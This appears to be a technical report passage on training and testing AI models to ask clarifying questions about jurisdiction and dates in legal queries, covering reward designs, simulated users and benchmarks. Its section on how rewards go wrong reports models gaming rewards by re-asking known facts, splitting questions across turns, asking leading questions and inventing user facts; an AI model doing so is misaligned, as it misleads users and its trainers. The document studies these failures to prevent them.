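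The same items can supply preference pairs. When the lease date is missing, asking for it should rank above the answer "14 days" and the questions "Which state are you in?" and "Could you give me more details?" When the message is complete, the correct answer should rank above any question. In the heating example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, the reply that asks for the missing facts should rank above one that states a universal deadline and one that refuses to answer.

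The team has to keep all variants of an item in the same set when it divides its data into training and test sets, as Yang and colleagues did with their groups of facts. If the San Diego version were in the training set and the Queens version in the test set, the model might score well only because it remembered the item.

Nobody has established the best proportion of "ask" items. *When to Ask, When to Answer* studies how to work out what a speaker is referring to. In its data, two-thirds of the conversations need no question, a quarter need exactly one, and only 162 of 11,082 need three. The researchers made more of the rare cases from real conversations by changing which referents remained possible, without inventing any text. A team working on jurisdiction could start from the proportions in its own users' questions and make extra examples by deleting two or three facts from complete ones.

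### A documented pipeline from software engineering

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built a similar training set for programming. Bug reports often leave out details such as the error message or software version. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to turn real reports into training examples in four steps.

1. Remove selected information from the report.
2. Compare the shortened report with the original to identify what is missing.
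3. Turn each gap into a clarifying question.
4. Discard questions that mention things found only in the original.

The result was 3,000 examples for supervised training and 1,000 separate ones for reinforcement learning.

The last step prevents the model from learning to ask about things it couldn't have known. A legal version needs a more careful filter, which discards questions that use facts found only in the user's hidden profile but keeps those that use facts from the law. If a user says only that she rented a flat, the filter should discard "Was your flat in Queens rent-stabilised?" because it draws on her profile. It should keep "Did you sign before 15 November 2025?" even if she never mentioned that date, because the date comes from the rule.

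For a related test set, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each of 500 reports in three ways, leaving out different kinds of information. They told it to write like a real developer and not to mention that anything was missing. They then checked 50 rewrites by hand to see whether the right information had been removed, the rest was intact and the report still sounded plausible. All three checks apply directly to deposit questions.

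Supervised training alone helped only slightly. A programming agent working from incomplete reports solved 22.4% of tasks without clarification and 24.2% when the trained model asked questions. It solved 41.6% when it had the full reports. The model often asked for details already in the report, and it relied on questions that would fit almost any fault.

A legal assistant could easily pick up both habits. It might ask a tenant in Queens which state she lives in, or ask everybody to "share your location and any relevant details". The researchers dealt with these habits during reinforcement learning, but a team can also include examples of them in its preference data as rejected responses. User questions that already include every necessary fact help with the first habit. Questions from the same place that are missing different facts help with the second, because no stock reply suits them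 all.

### Simulated users who don't always help

Most simulated users are very cooperative. The one in Zhao and colleagues' work knows every missing detail and provides whatever the assistant asks for, but volunteers nothing more. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites several findings that simulated users cooperate too readily and know too much. An assistant trained only with such users would never learn what to do when a tenant doesn't know whether her flat is rent-stabilised.

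The assistant may also ask for something that isn't in the profile. Vijayvargiya and colleagues judged that only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were for missing information that the original report could supply. A simulated user must be able to say "I don't know" when the profile doesn't contain the answer, because the language model playing the user may otherwise invent a fact that changes the correct answer.

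*MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulator to reproduce 13 realistic user behaviours, including failing to cooperate with clarifying questions. Its simulated users can withhold only information they have, which keeps refusing to answer separate from not knowing the answer. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) simulates users who go off topic or send unfinished messages.

Here is how some of these users might behave in the cases from earlier sections.

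| User | Reply | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't know | "No idea if it's rent-stabilised." | suggest checking the lease, then give both cases |
| refuses | "I'd rather not say what my visa allows." | give both cases without asking again |
| gives a wrong date | "January 2026", then later "I signed it nearly two years ago" | point out the conflict and ask which is right |
| names two places, one irrelevant | "The flat was in Houston, but I'm in Leeds now." | apply Texas law |
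| names two places, both relevant | "I've just left flats in Houston and Leeds." | give both deadlines, or ask which deposit she means |
| wanders | "He keeps going on about the carpet." | ask once more where the flat was |

Wrong replies from the simulated user need the most planning. A prompt in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tells the simulator to make little effort and occasionally give incorrect dates. This is realistic, but if the simulator picks the mistakes itself, the team may not know which answer to count as correct. It is safer for the user's profile to include both the true date and the date the user will give. If nothing in the conversation reveals the mistake, the assistant should get full marks for applying the law to the date it was given, provided it repeats that date so the user can correct it.

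The profile should also record which facts the user knows and which she will share. A short program can then choose what she reveals, and the language model only puts it into words. This makes the model less likely to leak facts, and the program can pick a different behaviour for each run of the same item.

Simulating users who leave at random may not be worth the effort. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained two assistants to find out what picture a user wanted, one with patient simulated users and the other with simulated users who stopped answering at an unpredictable point. When tested on impatient simulated users with a fixed number of questions, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the missing details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

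The researchers then had 76 people use the assistant that was trained on patient users. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture, compared with 4.9 for the untrained model, and got pictures closer to what they wanted. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, a simulated tenant should be more likely to leave after a pointless question than after a useful one.

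### Keeping the answers current

Training conversations are easier to update if the team keeps a table of legal rules as the master copy and generates the conversations from it. If the team stores only finished conversations, it has to search thousands of them for the old deadline when the law changes. Each row of the table needs the dates when the rule starts and ends, the event those dates refer to (such as signing a lease or holding an election), and the date someone last checked the official source.

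When the law changes, the team closes the old row and adds a new one. It shouldn't delete the old row, because the old rule still applies to a rent-stabilised tenant with a lease from March 2025. If a rule has a known end date, the team should check what applies after it. For example, Arizona's limit of five calendar days for confirming a signature covers elections only up to 2026, so the generator should make no examples about a 2027 ballot until someone has confirmed the rule for that year.

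The team also has to recalculate the labels. Before New York changed its law, a rent-stabilised tenant's deadline didn't depend on the lease date, so asking for the date would have been over-asking. The change made the lease date a deciding fact. Once the last of the old leases has ended and those tenants have settled their deposits, the question will be unnecessary again.

It is better not to train the model to memorize deadlines, because updating the table doesn't update what the model has learned. Each example can instead include today's date and the text of the official rule, as if the assistant had just found it in a search. The model then practises reading the rule and applying it to the user's facts, which remains useful after the deadline changes.

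### Avoiding a set full of American states

American law varies by state, so a table with one row per jurisdiction can be mostly American. If a team covers all 50 states and 10 other countries and picks rows at random, 83% of its examples will be American. If it picks a country first and then a region within it, the American share falls to 9%, which may be too low for a product with many American users. The team should choose each country's share deliberately, set a minimum for small countries, and include other countries' internal divisions, such as Scotland and New South Wales.

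Convenience adds to this tendency, since the collection of state housing questions already includes answers and statutes. *INCLUDE-2.0* helps offset it because it covers 127 combinations of language and country, and ten of its languages appear in more than one country. The team should also mix languages and places within its own items. If every Spanish question is about Spain or Mexico, the model will learn to infer the country from the language, so some Spanish questions should concern Texas or Honduras, and some should leave the place out.

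The model that writes the example responses may also assume that users are American. When the country is unknown, *WildSEEK*'s list flags responses that treat the IRS as the default tax authority, present "$250,000 insured" as a universal limit on protected savings, or assume that an employer can dismiss people at will. A team can check every generated response against this list before training and rewrite the ones that fail.

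## Training a model when and how to ask

A model trained on examples of clarifying questions can copy their wording without learning which messages need one. Most recent methods therefore add reinforcement learning on whole conversations, which requires the team to choose what to reward.

### What prompting and imitation achieve

Li and colleagues, whose prompted model asked for clarification more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, compared simple approaches with their own method, CIGAsk. They used PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial reports. About 16% of its questions are ambiguous, and some of these leave out the year, much as a legal question can leave out a date. Every row in the table uses the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is F1 out of 100, which measures word overlap between the final answer and the correct one.

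| Approach | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Asks when it is clear | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 31.2 |
| fixed instruction to ask first | 100% | 100% | 17.7 |
| prompt that lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.1 |
| supervised training | 0% | 0% | 58.1 |
| CIGAsk | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 |

Asking every time did worse than never asking. One reason may be that vague questions don't help. When a simulated user asked for an "operating loss carryforward" without giving a year, a prompted model replied, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and then found the right figure.

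After supervised training to imitate about 1,300 conversations built around clarification, the model never asked a question in the test. Other teams had more success with imitation. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained another small model, Zephyr 7B, to imitate 250 PACIFIC conversations, and it chose correctly between asking and answering 93.1% of the time. Most of the questions are clear, so a model could score well on that measure by always answering. But Zephyr also scored 86.9 out of 100 on a measure that gives asking and answering equal weight, so it had learned to ask.

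Imitation can therefore work, but it rewards the model only for resembling the examples and doesn't penalize it for guessing the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues also found that imitation improved their model's questioning but made it worse at other tasks, particularly conversations about health.

### How CIGAsk scores a conversation

At each step, the model can think in private text, ask the simulated user a question, or give an answer, which ends the conversation. It can ask up to three questions. GPT-4o plays the user. It has the complete question and is instructed to give no figures, reveal only the detail the model asks about, and push back if the model's question is vague.

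The model attempts each training question five times. A technique called GRPO then makes attempts that score above the average of the five more likely and the rest less likely. The score combines the accuracy of the final answer, a reward for each useful question, and a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.

To find out whether a question was useful, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. The frozen model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed. The gain is the difference between the logarithms:

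gain = ln *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(correct answer | conversation without it)

Suppose a tenant asks how long her landlord has to return her deposit. She rented in Texas, so the correct answer is 30 days. The model asks where she rented, and her reply raises the frozen model's probability of "30 days" from 0.2 to 0.6. The gain in log probability is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = ln 3, or about 1.10. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, so the reward for the question is 0.33.

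If the model had asked for "more details" and the tenant had replied "What do you need to know?", the probability would likely have stayed near 0.2 and the question would have earned almost nothing. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2, so one question can earn at most 0.6 and lose at most 0.15.

The bonus for the decision to ask depends on whether the training data labels the question ambiguous.

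| Label | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares attempts at the same question, so only the difference between the two columns matters. The bonus for asking is 0.6 higher than for not asking if the question is ambiguous, and 0.3 lower if it is clear. The bonus therefore encourages asking about ambiguous questions more strongly than it discourages asking about clear ones.

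The totals below add up the three parts for the Texan tenant, counting a correct final answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. They are rough because CIGAsk standardises the gains separately before combining them with the rest.

| Her message | What the model does | Accuracy | Gain × 0.3 | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no place | asks where the home was, answers correctly | 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 1.63 |
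| no place | guesses correctly | 1 | none | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| no place | asks for "more details", guesses wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| no place | guesses wrongly | 0 | none | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| names Texas | answers correctly | 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| names Texas | asks where the home was, answers correctly | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

A useless question followed by a wrong answer still scores higher than a wrong guess, so the bonus alone would encourage the model to ask anything at all. The gain is meant to make its questions useful.

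### What each part contributes

Li and colleagues retrained the model several times, leaving out one part each time. The last column covers only conversations in which the model asked a question, so each row describes a different set of questions.

| Version | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | F1 | F1 after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| without the gain | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
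| without the bonus | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| without either | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| gain measured by the model in training, not a frozen copy | 23.3% | 9.8% | 60.7 | 35.9 |

The bonus did the most to teach the model when to ask, and the gain made its questions more useful. The last row shows why the frozen copy should measure the value of the questions. If the model in training measures it instead, the reward shifts whenever that model changes.

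Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so small differences may be luck. When the researchers changed the size of the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5, F1 fell to about 70. That is lower than the F1 of the version with no gain, so the method may need careful tuning.

The complete version also makes many unnecessary requests for clarification. About 160 of every 1,000 PACIFIC questions are ambiguous. At the rates above, the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of those and 218 of the clear ones, so three in five of its requests would be unnecessary. The same method did much better with another base model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and only 3.1% of clear ones. At those rates, about one request in six would be unnecessary.

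The results also depend on which model plays the simulated user. With a small model in that role, CIGAsk learned to ask about only 46.2% of the ambiguous questions. The researchers checked eight of the small model's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. A slightly larger open model gave a suitable reply in all eight cases and produced nearly the same results as GPT-4o.

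### Rewarding the right action or the whole conversation

Chen and colleagues' method, ACT, trains a model to choose between asking and answering. A large model writes a rejected alternative that takes the wrong action, either a direct answer where a question is right or a question where an answer is right. Preference training then favours the right action.

The model also writes its own responses during training. If it chooses the wrong action, its response becomes the rejected one. If it chooses the right action, the conversation continues with a simulated user, and the response counts as preferred only if the final answer is good enough.

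With 50 training conversations, ACT scored 82.2 for choosing between asking and answering, compared with 69.0 for imitation. Its F1 after asking was 57.2, compared with 43.5. Without the simulated continuation, ACT's score for choosing hardly changed (81.4), but its F1 after asking fell to 50.1. This fits the earlier finding that a model learns to ask better questions when its training includes what follows them. With 250 conversations, ACT's lead in choosing the right action shrank to less than three points, so the method is most useful to a team with few examples.

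*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken et al., 2024) rewards whole conversations instead. A simulated user has a detailed personality and a request, such as help preparing for a job interview. GPT-4 reads the personality and writes an ideal response. The model being trained can't see the personality, so it has to ask questions. It tries ten conversations for each user and request, and is trained on the one that makes the ideal response most probable. After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of cases.

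The 72% was measured with the simulated user the model had trained with, and the best results with two others were between 62% and 65%. Every training conversation includes a question, so the method teaches a model what to ask but gives it no practice in answering without asking. That is a serious omission for cases where the model may not need to ask, such as when a tenant has already named her city.

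### Listing the missing facts

Zhao and colleagues give the scoring model a list of the facts missing from each question. Their rewards are simple enough to copy.

| When | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| before the last turn | answers | −2 |
| before the last turn | asks about none of the listed facts | −0.8 |
| before the last turn | asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| before the last turn | asks about all of them | 1 |
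| last turn | answers correctly | 1 |
| last turn | answers wrongly | −1 |
| last turn | asks again | −2 |

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. The trained model also obtained every listed fact before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% of the answers right while obtaining every fact in only 12.4% of cases, so many of the listed facts were probably unnecessary or easy to guess.

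A team that has recorded the missing facts for each legal question already has a list of facts to ask about, but the list has to change during the conversation. For example, the date of the lease belongs on the list only after the tenant has said that her New York flat is rent-stabilised.

### Putting a price on questions

A fixed reward gives every user the same assistant, but someone who is driving may prefer a short question to a long answer. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train one model whose behaviour depends on two prices in its prompt:

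score = accuracy − *α* × number of questions − *β* × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100. The model can give one answer, give several answers for different interpretations of the request, or ask a clarifying question. Suppose a tenant is equally likely to have rented in California, Texas, New York or England, and each question lowers the score by 20 points.

| Response | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.7 | *β* = 5 |
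|---|---|---|---|
| "21 days" (right for one tenant in four) | 24.8 | 23.6 | 15 |
| a 34-word answer covering all four places | 96.6 | 76.2 | −70 |
| a question, then a two-word answer | 79.8 | 78.6 | 70 |

As the penalty per word increases, the best choice changes from giving a long answer to asking a clarifying question. To teach this, the researchers run many conversations for each user question and find the sequence of actions with the best average score across everything the user might have meant, so guessing doesn't become the best policy just because it happens to be right for one user.

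The trained model, Gemma 2 9B, appropriately asked less often when questions carried a penalty. In general-knowledge conversations, it asked 54.8% of the time with no penalty and 18.3% with a 20-point penalty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had only a prompt explaining the penalties, asked more often as the penalty rose, from 23.6% to 49.6%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 33.9% to 22.4%.

The trained model was less reliable on individual questions. It made the right change on only 45% of the questions where it should have started or stopped asking when the penalty rose from 0 to 20. On PACIFIC, the figure was 62%.

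Li and colleagues point out that CIGAsk, trained on the same base model, asks about far more of the ambiguous PACIFIC questions (81.3% against 42.9%). The comparison is a little unfair, since the 42.9% includes conversations in which each clarifying question carried a 20-point penalty.

### Limited questions and real users

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* has the strongest evidence that training with simulated users can help real people. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question for each detail missing from a picture request, and its reward was the share of those details it recovered.

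Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the simulated user answered every question. When the assistant couldn't ask questions, the share was about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

Each of the 76 people in the trial completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered questions until they wanted to stop. The trained assistant got closer matches with fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people wrote about 17 more words per answer. Rounds with the trained assistant were still shorter, averaging 440 seconds compared with 534 for the untrained one.

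The benefit was clearest when people answered three to five questions. The researchers found no reliable benefit after only one answer, and a question about a deposit often needs only one. A person describing a photograph can also look at it again, while a tenant may not know whether her flat is rent-stabilised.

The trial doesn't show whether the assistant had learned when to stop, because both versions kept asking until the person wanted to stop or they had asked 15 questions. In simulations where the trained assistants could choose when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the missing information.

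### How rewards go wrong

The most obvious risk is that the model will ask unnecessary questions. The rewards used by Zhao and colleagues penalise any answer before the last turn, so a tenant who had given all the facts would still be asked questions. This is another reason to also train on messages that include all the needed facts, and to reward the model for answering them at once.

Rewarding individual questions can also encourage a model to ask them in separate turns. Suppose two facts are missing, and asking for both together scores 1, while asking separately scores 0.8 each time. If a team adds up the scores across turns, the model gets 1.6 for making the user reply twice. A large enough penalty for each extra turn would remove this incentive, although separate questions are still better when the second depends on the reply to the first.

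If training doesn't penalize extra words, a model may pack several questions into one. The longer questions in the picture trial could be a mild case of this. The people in that trial seemed able to handle them, but a frightened tenant might not be.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that a model could score well by asking for things the user had already said, because the user can always answer such questions. Their remedy was a series of checks on each set of questions:

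1. How many ask for something the bug report already contains?
2. How many are generic, or close copies of other questions?
3. How many could the user answer?
4. How much does the requested information usually help an agent fix the bug?

A set that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. After this training, the model helped a programming agent solve 36.8% of 250 tasks, asking an average of 3.0 questions. With GPT-5's help, the agent solved 35.6%, with an average of 5.1 questions. The difference is only three tasks, so the main benefit is that users answer fewer questions. Without the third check, the success rate fell to 24.4%, about the same as with imitation alone. For deposits, the fourth check could give more weight to the place than to the date of the lease, since the place changes the answer for far more people.

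Leading questions are harder to catch. If the model asks a Texan, "Was the home in Texas?", the question looks excellent because she says yes. *STaR-GATE* keeps the best of ten conversations for training, so it could easily reward such a lucky guess. CIGAsk offers some protection because it leaves the model's question in the conversation when it removes the reply. If the word "Texas" in the question already raises the probability of "30 days" to 0.5 and the reply raises it to 0.6, the question earns only 0.3 × ln 1.2, or about 0.05.

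Since real users may agree with a wrong guess about where they are, a team can also test each question on simulated users from several places and have some of them agree with wrong guesses. A question that works only for Texans will then score badly.

Li and colleagues saw some models write the user's reply as well as their own question, or restate the request without asking anything. CIGAsk subtracts 0.3 for a malformed question. When Andukuri and colleagues trained a model on questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal responses, it invented facts about users, because those responses contained details that the users had never mentioned. A legal model trained this way might tell a tenant that her flat is rent-stabilised when she hasn't said so.

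A test can also make a poor training reward. *WildSEEK* gives full marks to an answer based on American rules if it explicitly warns that they apply only in the US. This is a reasonable way to detect unstated assumptions, but as a training reward it would favor adding "this applies in the US" to every answer as much as finding out where the user lives.

### What must change for place and date

Tests of these methods covered subjects such as financial reports, general knowledge, medicine, programming and pictures, but none shows that a model will learn to ask which law applies. Li and colleagues applied CIGAsk to three sets of questions, but they trained a separate model for each, so the results mainly show that the method transfers. The PACIFIC model asked "Which year are you asking about?" when a general-knowledge question concerned the Oscar for best director "this month", which is a small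 sign that asking for a missing date can carry over.

The closest legal work does not aim to teach models to ask about jurisdiction. *RPS (2026)* uses reinforcement learning to select prompts that help a simulated lawyer obtain key facts from a client. *DLawBench (2026)*, a test of legal consultations, specifies which legal system applies, so a model can do well without asking where the client is. In *LexPilot (2026)*, a test based on Chinese civil cases, a specialised legal model was worse than most general models at asking for missing details, though relatively strong on another task. Teaching a model more law may therefore not teach it to ask for the details it needs.

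A legal version of any of these methods needs a correct answer for each combination of place, date and status. A program can use the simulated user's profile to look up that answer in the team's table of rules. Yang and colleagues write down typical mistakes for each legal issue, such as applying another jurisdiction's rule, and these mistakes would make good rejected responses for ACT.

The methods differ in what else a team would have to prepare.

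| Method from | What earns the reward | What a legal version needs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | a reply that makes the right answer more probable, and asking only when necessary | a label for each message |
| Chen and colleagues | the right action and a good final answer | conversations with the right action marked |
| Andukuri and colleagues | the conversation that best predicts an ideal response | user profiles and ideal responses |
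| Zhao and colleagues | questions about listed facts, and a correct answer | a list of deciding facts for each message |
| Berant and colleagues | accuracy, minus the price of questions and words | every possible case with its answer |

The labels for CIGAsk have to describe the message and not just its topic. The region-conditional labels from *INCLUDE-2.0* also cover questions that name the region, so a team that used them would give the model a bonus for asking where a tenant lives after she has said San Diego. Each conversation may also need more than one label, since the model may have to ask a rent-stabilised tenant in Queens a second question. CIGAsk gives the bonus only for asking, so it would also penalise a good conditional answer to an ambiguous message.

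The accuracy score needs to be stricter. CIGAsk counts shared words, so it would give "21 days" half marks when the right answer is "30 days". A legal scorer should compare the number, the event that starts the deadline period and any important condition. A penalty of 5 points a word would also deduct 10 points for adding "In Texas", which encourages the model to leave out the scope of its answer. The team should exempt the place, the date and necessary conditions from the penalty.

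A good question gets no reward if the frozen model lacks information about the local law, which is also a problem when a team judges a question by the final answer. The frozen model's input should therefore include the official rules for all the likely jurisdictions, just as the input in PACIFIC includes the financial tables.

The mix of simulated users also affects whether the model learns to ask. If nearly all of them rent in California and the frozen model already assumes California, the reply "California" adds almost nothing, so the model being trained learns not to ask. CIGAsk was tested only in English, but Wang and Suresh found that the assumed country changes with the language, so the simulated users need the same mix of languages and places as the training examples.

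The reward can also penalise a good question when the answer depends on two facts together. Suppose a tenant in Queens signed her lease in January 2026, so the answer is 14 days, and the frozen model starts with a probability of 0.95 for that answer. When she says that the flat is rent-stabilised, the probability falls to 0.8, because an older lease would have no fixed limit. The question about rent stabilisation is penalised, although it was the right one to ask. Her lease date then restores the probability, which makes up for the penalty.

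For a tenant with an old lease, the same first question might raise the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.2 and earn 0.42. The training set therefore needs enough tenants with old leases to make the question worthwhile on average.

Finally, the reward should reflect the harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose a correct answer earns 100 points, asking a question loses 20, a guess is right 90% of the time, and asking always leads to the right answer. Guessing averages 90 points and asking scores 80, so the model learns to guess. That may be fine for a library's opening hours. For an appeal deadline, the team could multiply the points for a correct answer by five. Guessing then averages 450 and asking scores 480, so the model learns to ask.

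In CIGAsk, multiplying the whole final score would have no effect, because the method divides each training question's scores by their spread. The team has to increase the accuracy part and leave the bonus unchanged. It should also penalise answers that overstate an appeal deadline more heavily than answers that understate it.

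## Testing whether the assistant asks when it should

After training, an assistant may ask more questions without giving better answers, so a team has to measure when the assistant asks, what it learns by asking and how the conversation ends.

### What to measure

Suppose a team runs 200 test conversations about deposits, and half of the opening questions lack a deciding fact.

| Measure | Example result |
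|---|---|
| Asking rate when a fact is missing | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Asking rate when nothing is missing | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Questions that obtain the deciding fact | 60 of the 80 (75%) |
| Correct final answers | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Answers for the wrong place | 24 of 200 (12%) |

The assistant asked a question in 80 of the 100 conversations where it needed a deciding fact, but it learned that fact in only 60. In the other 20 where it asked, the question may have been too general, such as "Could you give me more details?", and the user may have replied about the carpet instead of giving the deciding fact.

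Of the 50 wrong answers, 24 gave another place's law and 26 were wrong for some other reason, such as an outdated rule. Asking better questions could prevent only the first kind of error. Graders can tell the two kinds apart only if the answer key includes the answers for other likely places, dates and statuses as well as the correct one.

The team should record whether the assistant asked for a fact separately from whether it got an answer. The assistant shouldn't lose marks for asking a tenant whether her flat is rent-stabilised if she doesn't know. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026), a scoring scheme for medical answers, gives credit for an essential question even if the patient can't answer it. It gives less credit if the question comes too late to inform the decision, and useful extra questions don't make up for a missing essential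 one.

Conditional answers, which give the rule for each of several jurisdictions, need their own label. For example, "It's 21 days in California and 30 in Texas" doesn't ask where the user lives, but it gives a tenant in Texas the right deadline for the return of her deposit. It should count as a correct final answer for her and as a wrong one for a tenant in Leeds, because it doesn't cover England.

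### Why the first reply isn't enough

Scoring only the first reply penalizes asking in tests, as it does in training. If 40% of the simulated tenants rented in California, an assistant that always says "21 days" would score 40%, while one that always asks "Where was the home?" would score zero. A developer who used these scores to choose between the two would release the one that guesses.

A test that awards a point for any question also rewards useless ones. Stanford Law School's published criteria for legal answers include eliciting missing facts, such as location, and being specific to the user's jurisdiction. An assistant that asks a tenant "Where was the home?" meets the first criterion but can't meet the second until the tenant replies. The test should therefore continue until the assistant gives a final answer, allowing perhaps three questions before it must answer with what it knows.

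### How many of the questions are necessary

The two asking rates don't show how often users will find a question unnecessary. That also depends on how many conversations lack a fact. If *b* is the share that do, *A* is the asking rate for those and *F* is the asking rate for the rest, then

share of questions that are necessary = *bA* / (*bA* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

CIGAsk, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, produced a model with *A* = 87.3% and *F* = 26.0%. Here is how that model would do in 1,000 conversations.

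| Conversations that need a fact | Necessary questions | Unnecessary questions | Share necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 247 | 15% |
| 100 | 87 | 234 | 27% |
| 500 | 437 | 130 | 77% |

When 100 conversations need a fact, the model asks for one in about 321, and only 87 of those need it. When 500 do, more than three-quarters of its questions are necessary, although the model hasn't changed. A test set in which half of the users' questions are incomplete can therefore make an assistant look much less annoying than it will be in use. *F* would have to fall to about 2.4% for 80% of the assistant's questions to be necessary when one conversation in ten needs a fact.

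Overall accuracy at deciding whether to ask is misleading because it can favor an assistant that never asks. If 100 of 1,000 questions are incomplete, that assistant makes the right decision 90% of the time, while the CIGAsk model does so only 75% of the time, even though it catches most of the missing facts.

Whether 27% is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose, as earlier, that each question carries a loss of 5, a guess is right 60% of the time and nine users in ten reply usefully. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100, each necessary question prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 = 36, so asking does more good than guessing when more than 5/36, or 14%, of the questions are necessary. If a wrong answer carries a loss of only 20, the threshold rises to 69%. A team can therefore accept a much larger share of unnecessary questions about evictions than about library opening hours.

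### LexPilot

*LexPilot*, published in October 2026, follows a conversation from the missing fact to the final answer. It begins with a study of what people leave out when they describe a legal problem. The researchers recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law students, and chose 50 Chinese civil judgments that each depended on two disputed points. For each case, the students had two minutes to read the facts and claims, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff.

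The law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the disputed points. The students without legal training included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long, and 176 of their 400 messages lacked at least one of the two key details. Real plaintiffs have lived through their cases, so they may remember more than someone who has read about one for two minutes. But they may also leave out different things, particularly facts that hurt their case.

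For the main test, the researchers took 432 judgments covering 36 kinds of civil dispute and produced two consultations from each. One contained the necessary facts, and the other left out details the court's decision depended on. Both had the same number of turns, so a model couldn't tell them apart by length. Two legal experts checked and corrected the consultations.

The test has three tasks.

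1. Decide whether the consultation is complete. The prompt tells the model to predict the verdict if it is, and otherwise to ask for one missing fact.
2. Ask for a missing fact. Here the model knows that something is missing and gets two attempts. It succeeds if either question is relevant to the dispute and the user can answer it.
3. Predict the court's decision on each claim after up to three questions. The choices are supported, partly supported and dismissed.

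Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the ten models on the first task, with 0.72 out of 1. The score gives equal weight to complete and incomplete consultations. Claude Opus 5 recognised 83.6% of the incomplete ones but wrongly treated 38.7% of the complete ones as incomplete. At those rates, if one consultation in ten lacked a fact, about 19% of the model's questions would be necessary. The prompt may partly explain this, since the researchers accepted some over-asking to avoid premature verdicts.

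Claude Opus 5 was also the best at asking, but it still failed in 25.83% of consultations, a high rate for a task that required only one good question in two attempts. Models did worst when the dispute was about an amount of money, perhaps because the relevant figures were scattered across several facts.

The third task shows how much the questions helped. Its score is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers the score more than confusing two closer outcomes. The researchers also wrote dialogues in which the questions always obtained the missing facts and others in which they never did.

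| Model | Questions that miss the fact | No questions | The model's own questions | Questions that obtain the fact | Complete consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.386 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.373 | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.303 | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.592 |

Off-target questions made predictions worse than asking nothing, which is the best reason not to treat a high asking rate as a success. When three of the ten models chose their own questions, they closed 26% to 40% of the gap between predictions from an incomplete consultation and those from a complete one. Across all ten models, predictions after questioning were on average 23.84% worse than predictions from complete consultations.

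A gap of about 0.1 remained even when the models' questions obtained the missing facts. The models had seen those facts before writing the questions, so ordinary questioning is unlikely to do as well. The gap may come from spreading the facts across the conversation, as in the multi-turn experiments by Laban and colleagues.

All the cases fall under Chinese law, so no model had to ask which country or state the user was in. The missing details are facts of the dispute, such as who paid for a house. A team can copy the paired consultations and the comparison with complete facts, but it can't use the scores to predict how often an assistant will apply California law to a user in Texas.

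### Tests that leave out the jurisdiction

*InsufficiencyBench*, also from 2026, comes closer. Practising attorneys annotated 58 complete legal questions and 144 versions with something important missing, across 24 US jurisdictions. The median model of the ten tested found only 44% of the missing elements. Some models hedged about everything, while others answered based on assumptions they had made up. No model both handled the incomplete questions well and answered the complete ones directly.

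*Thomson* (2026), a report on legal language models, includes a similar test in which the missing information can be the jurisdiction. In one item, a goat injures two farmhands, and the question omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat.

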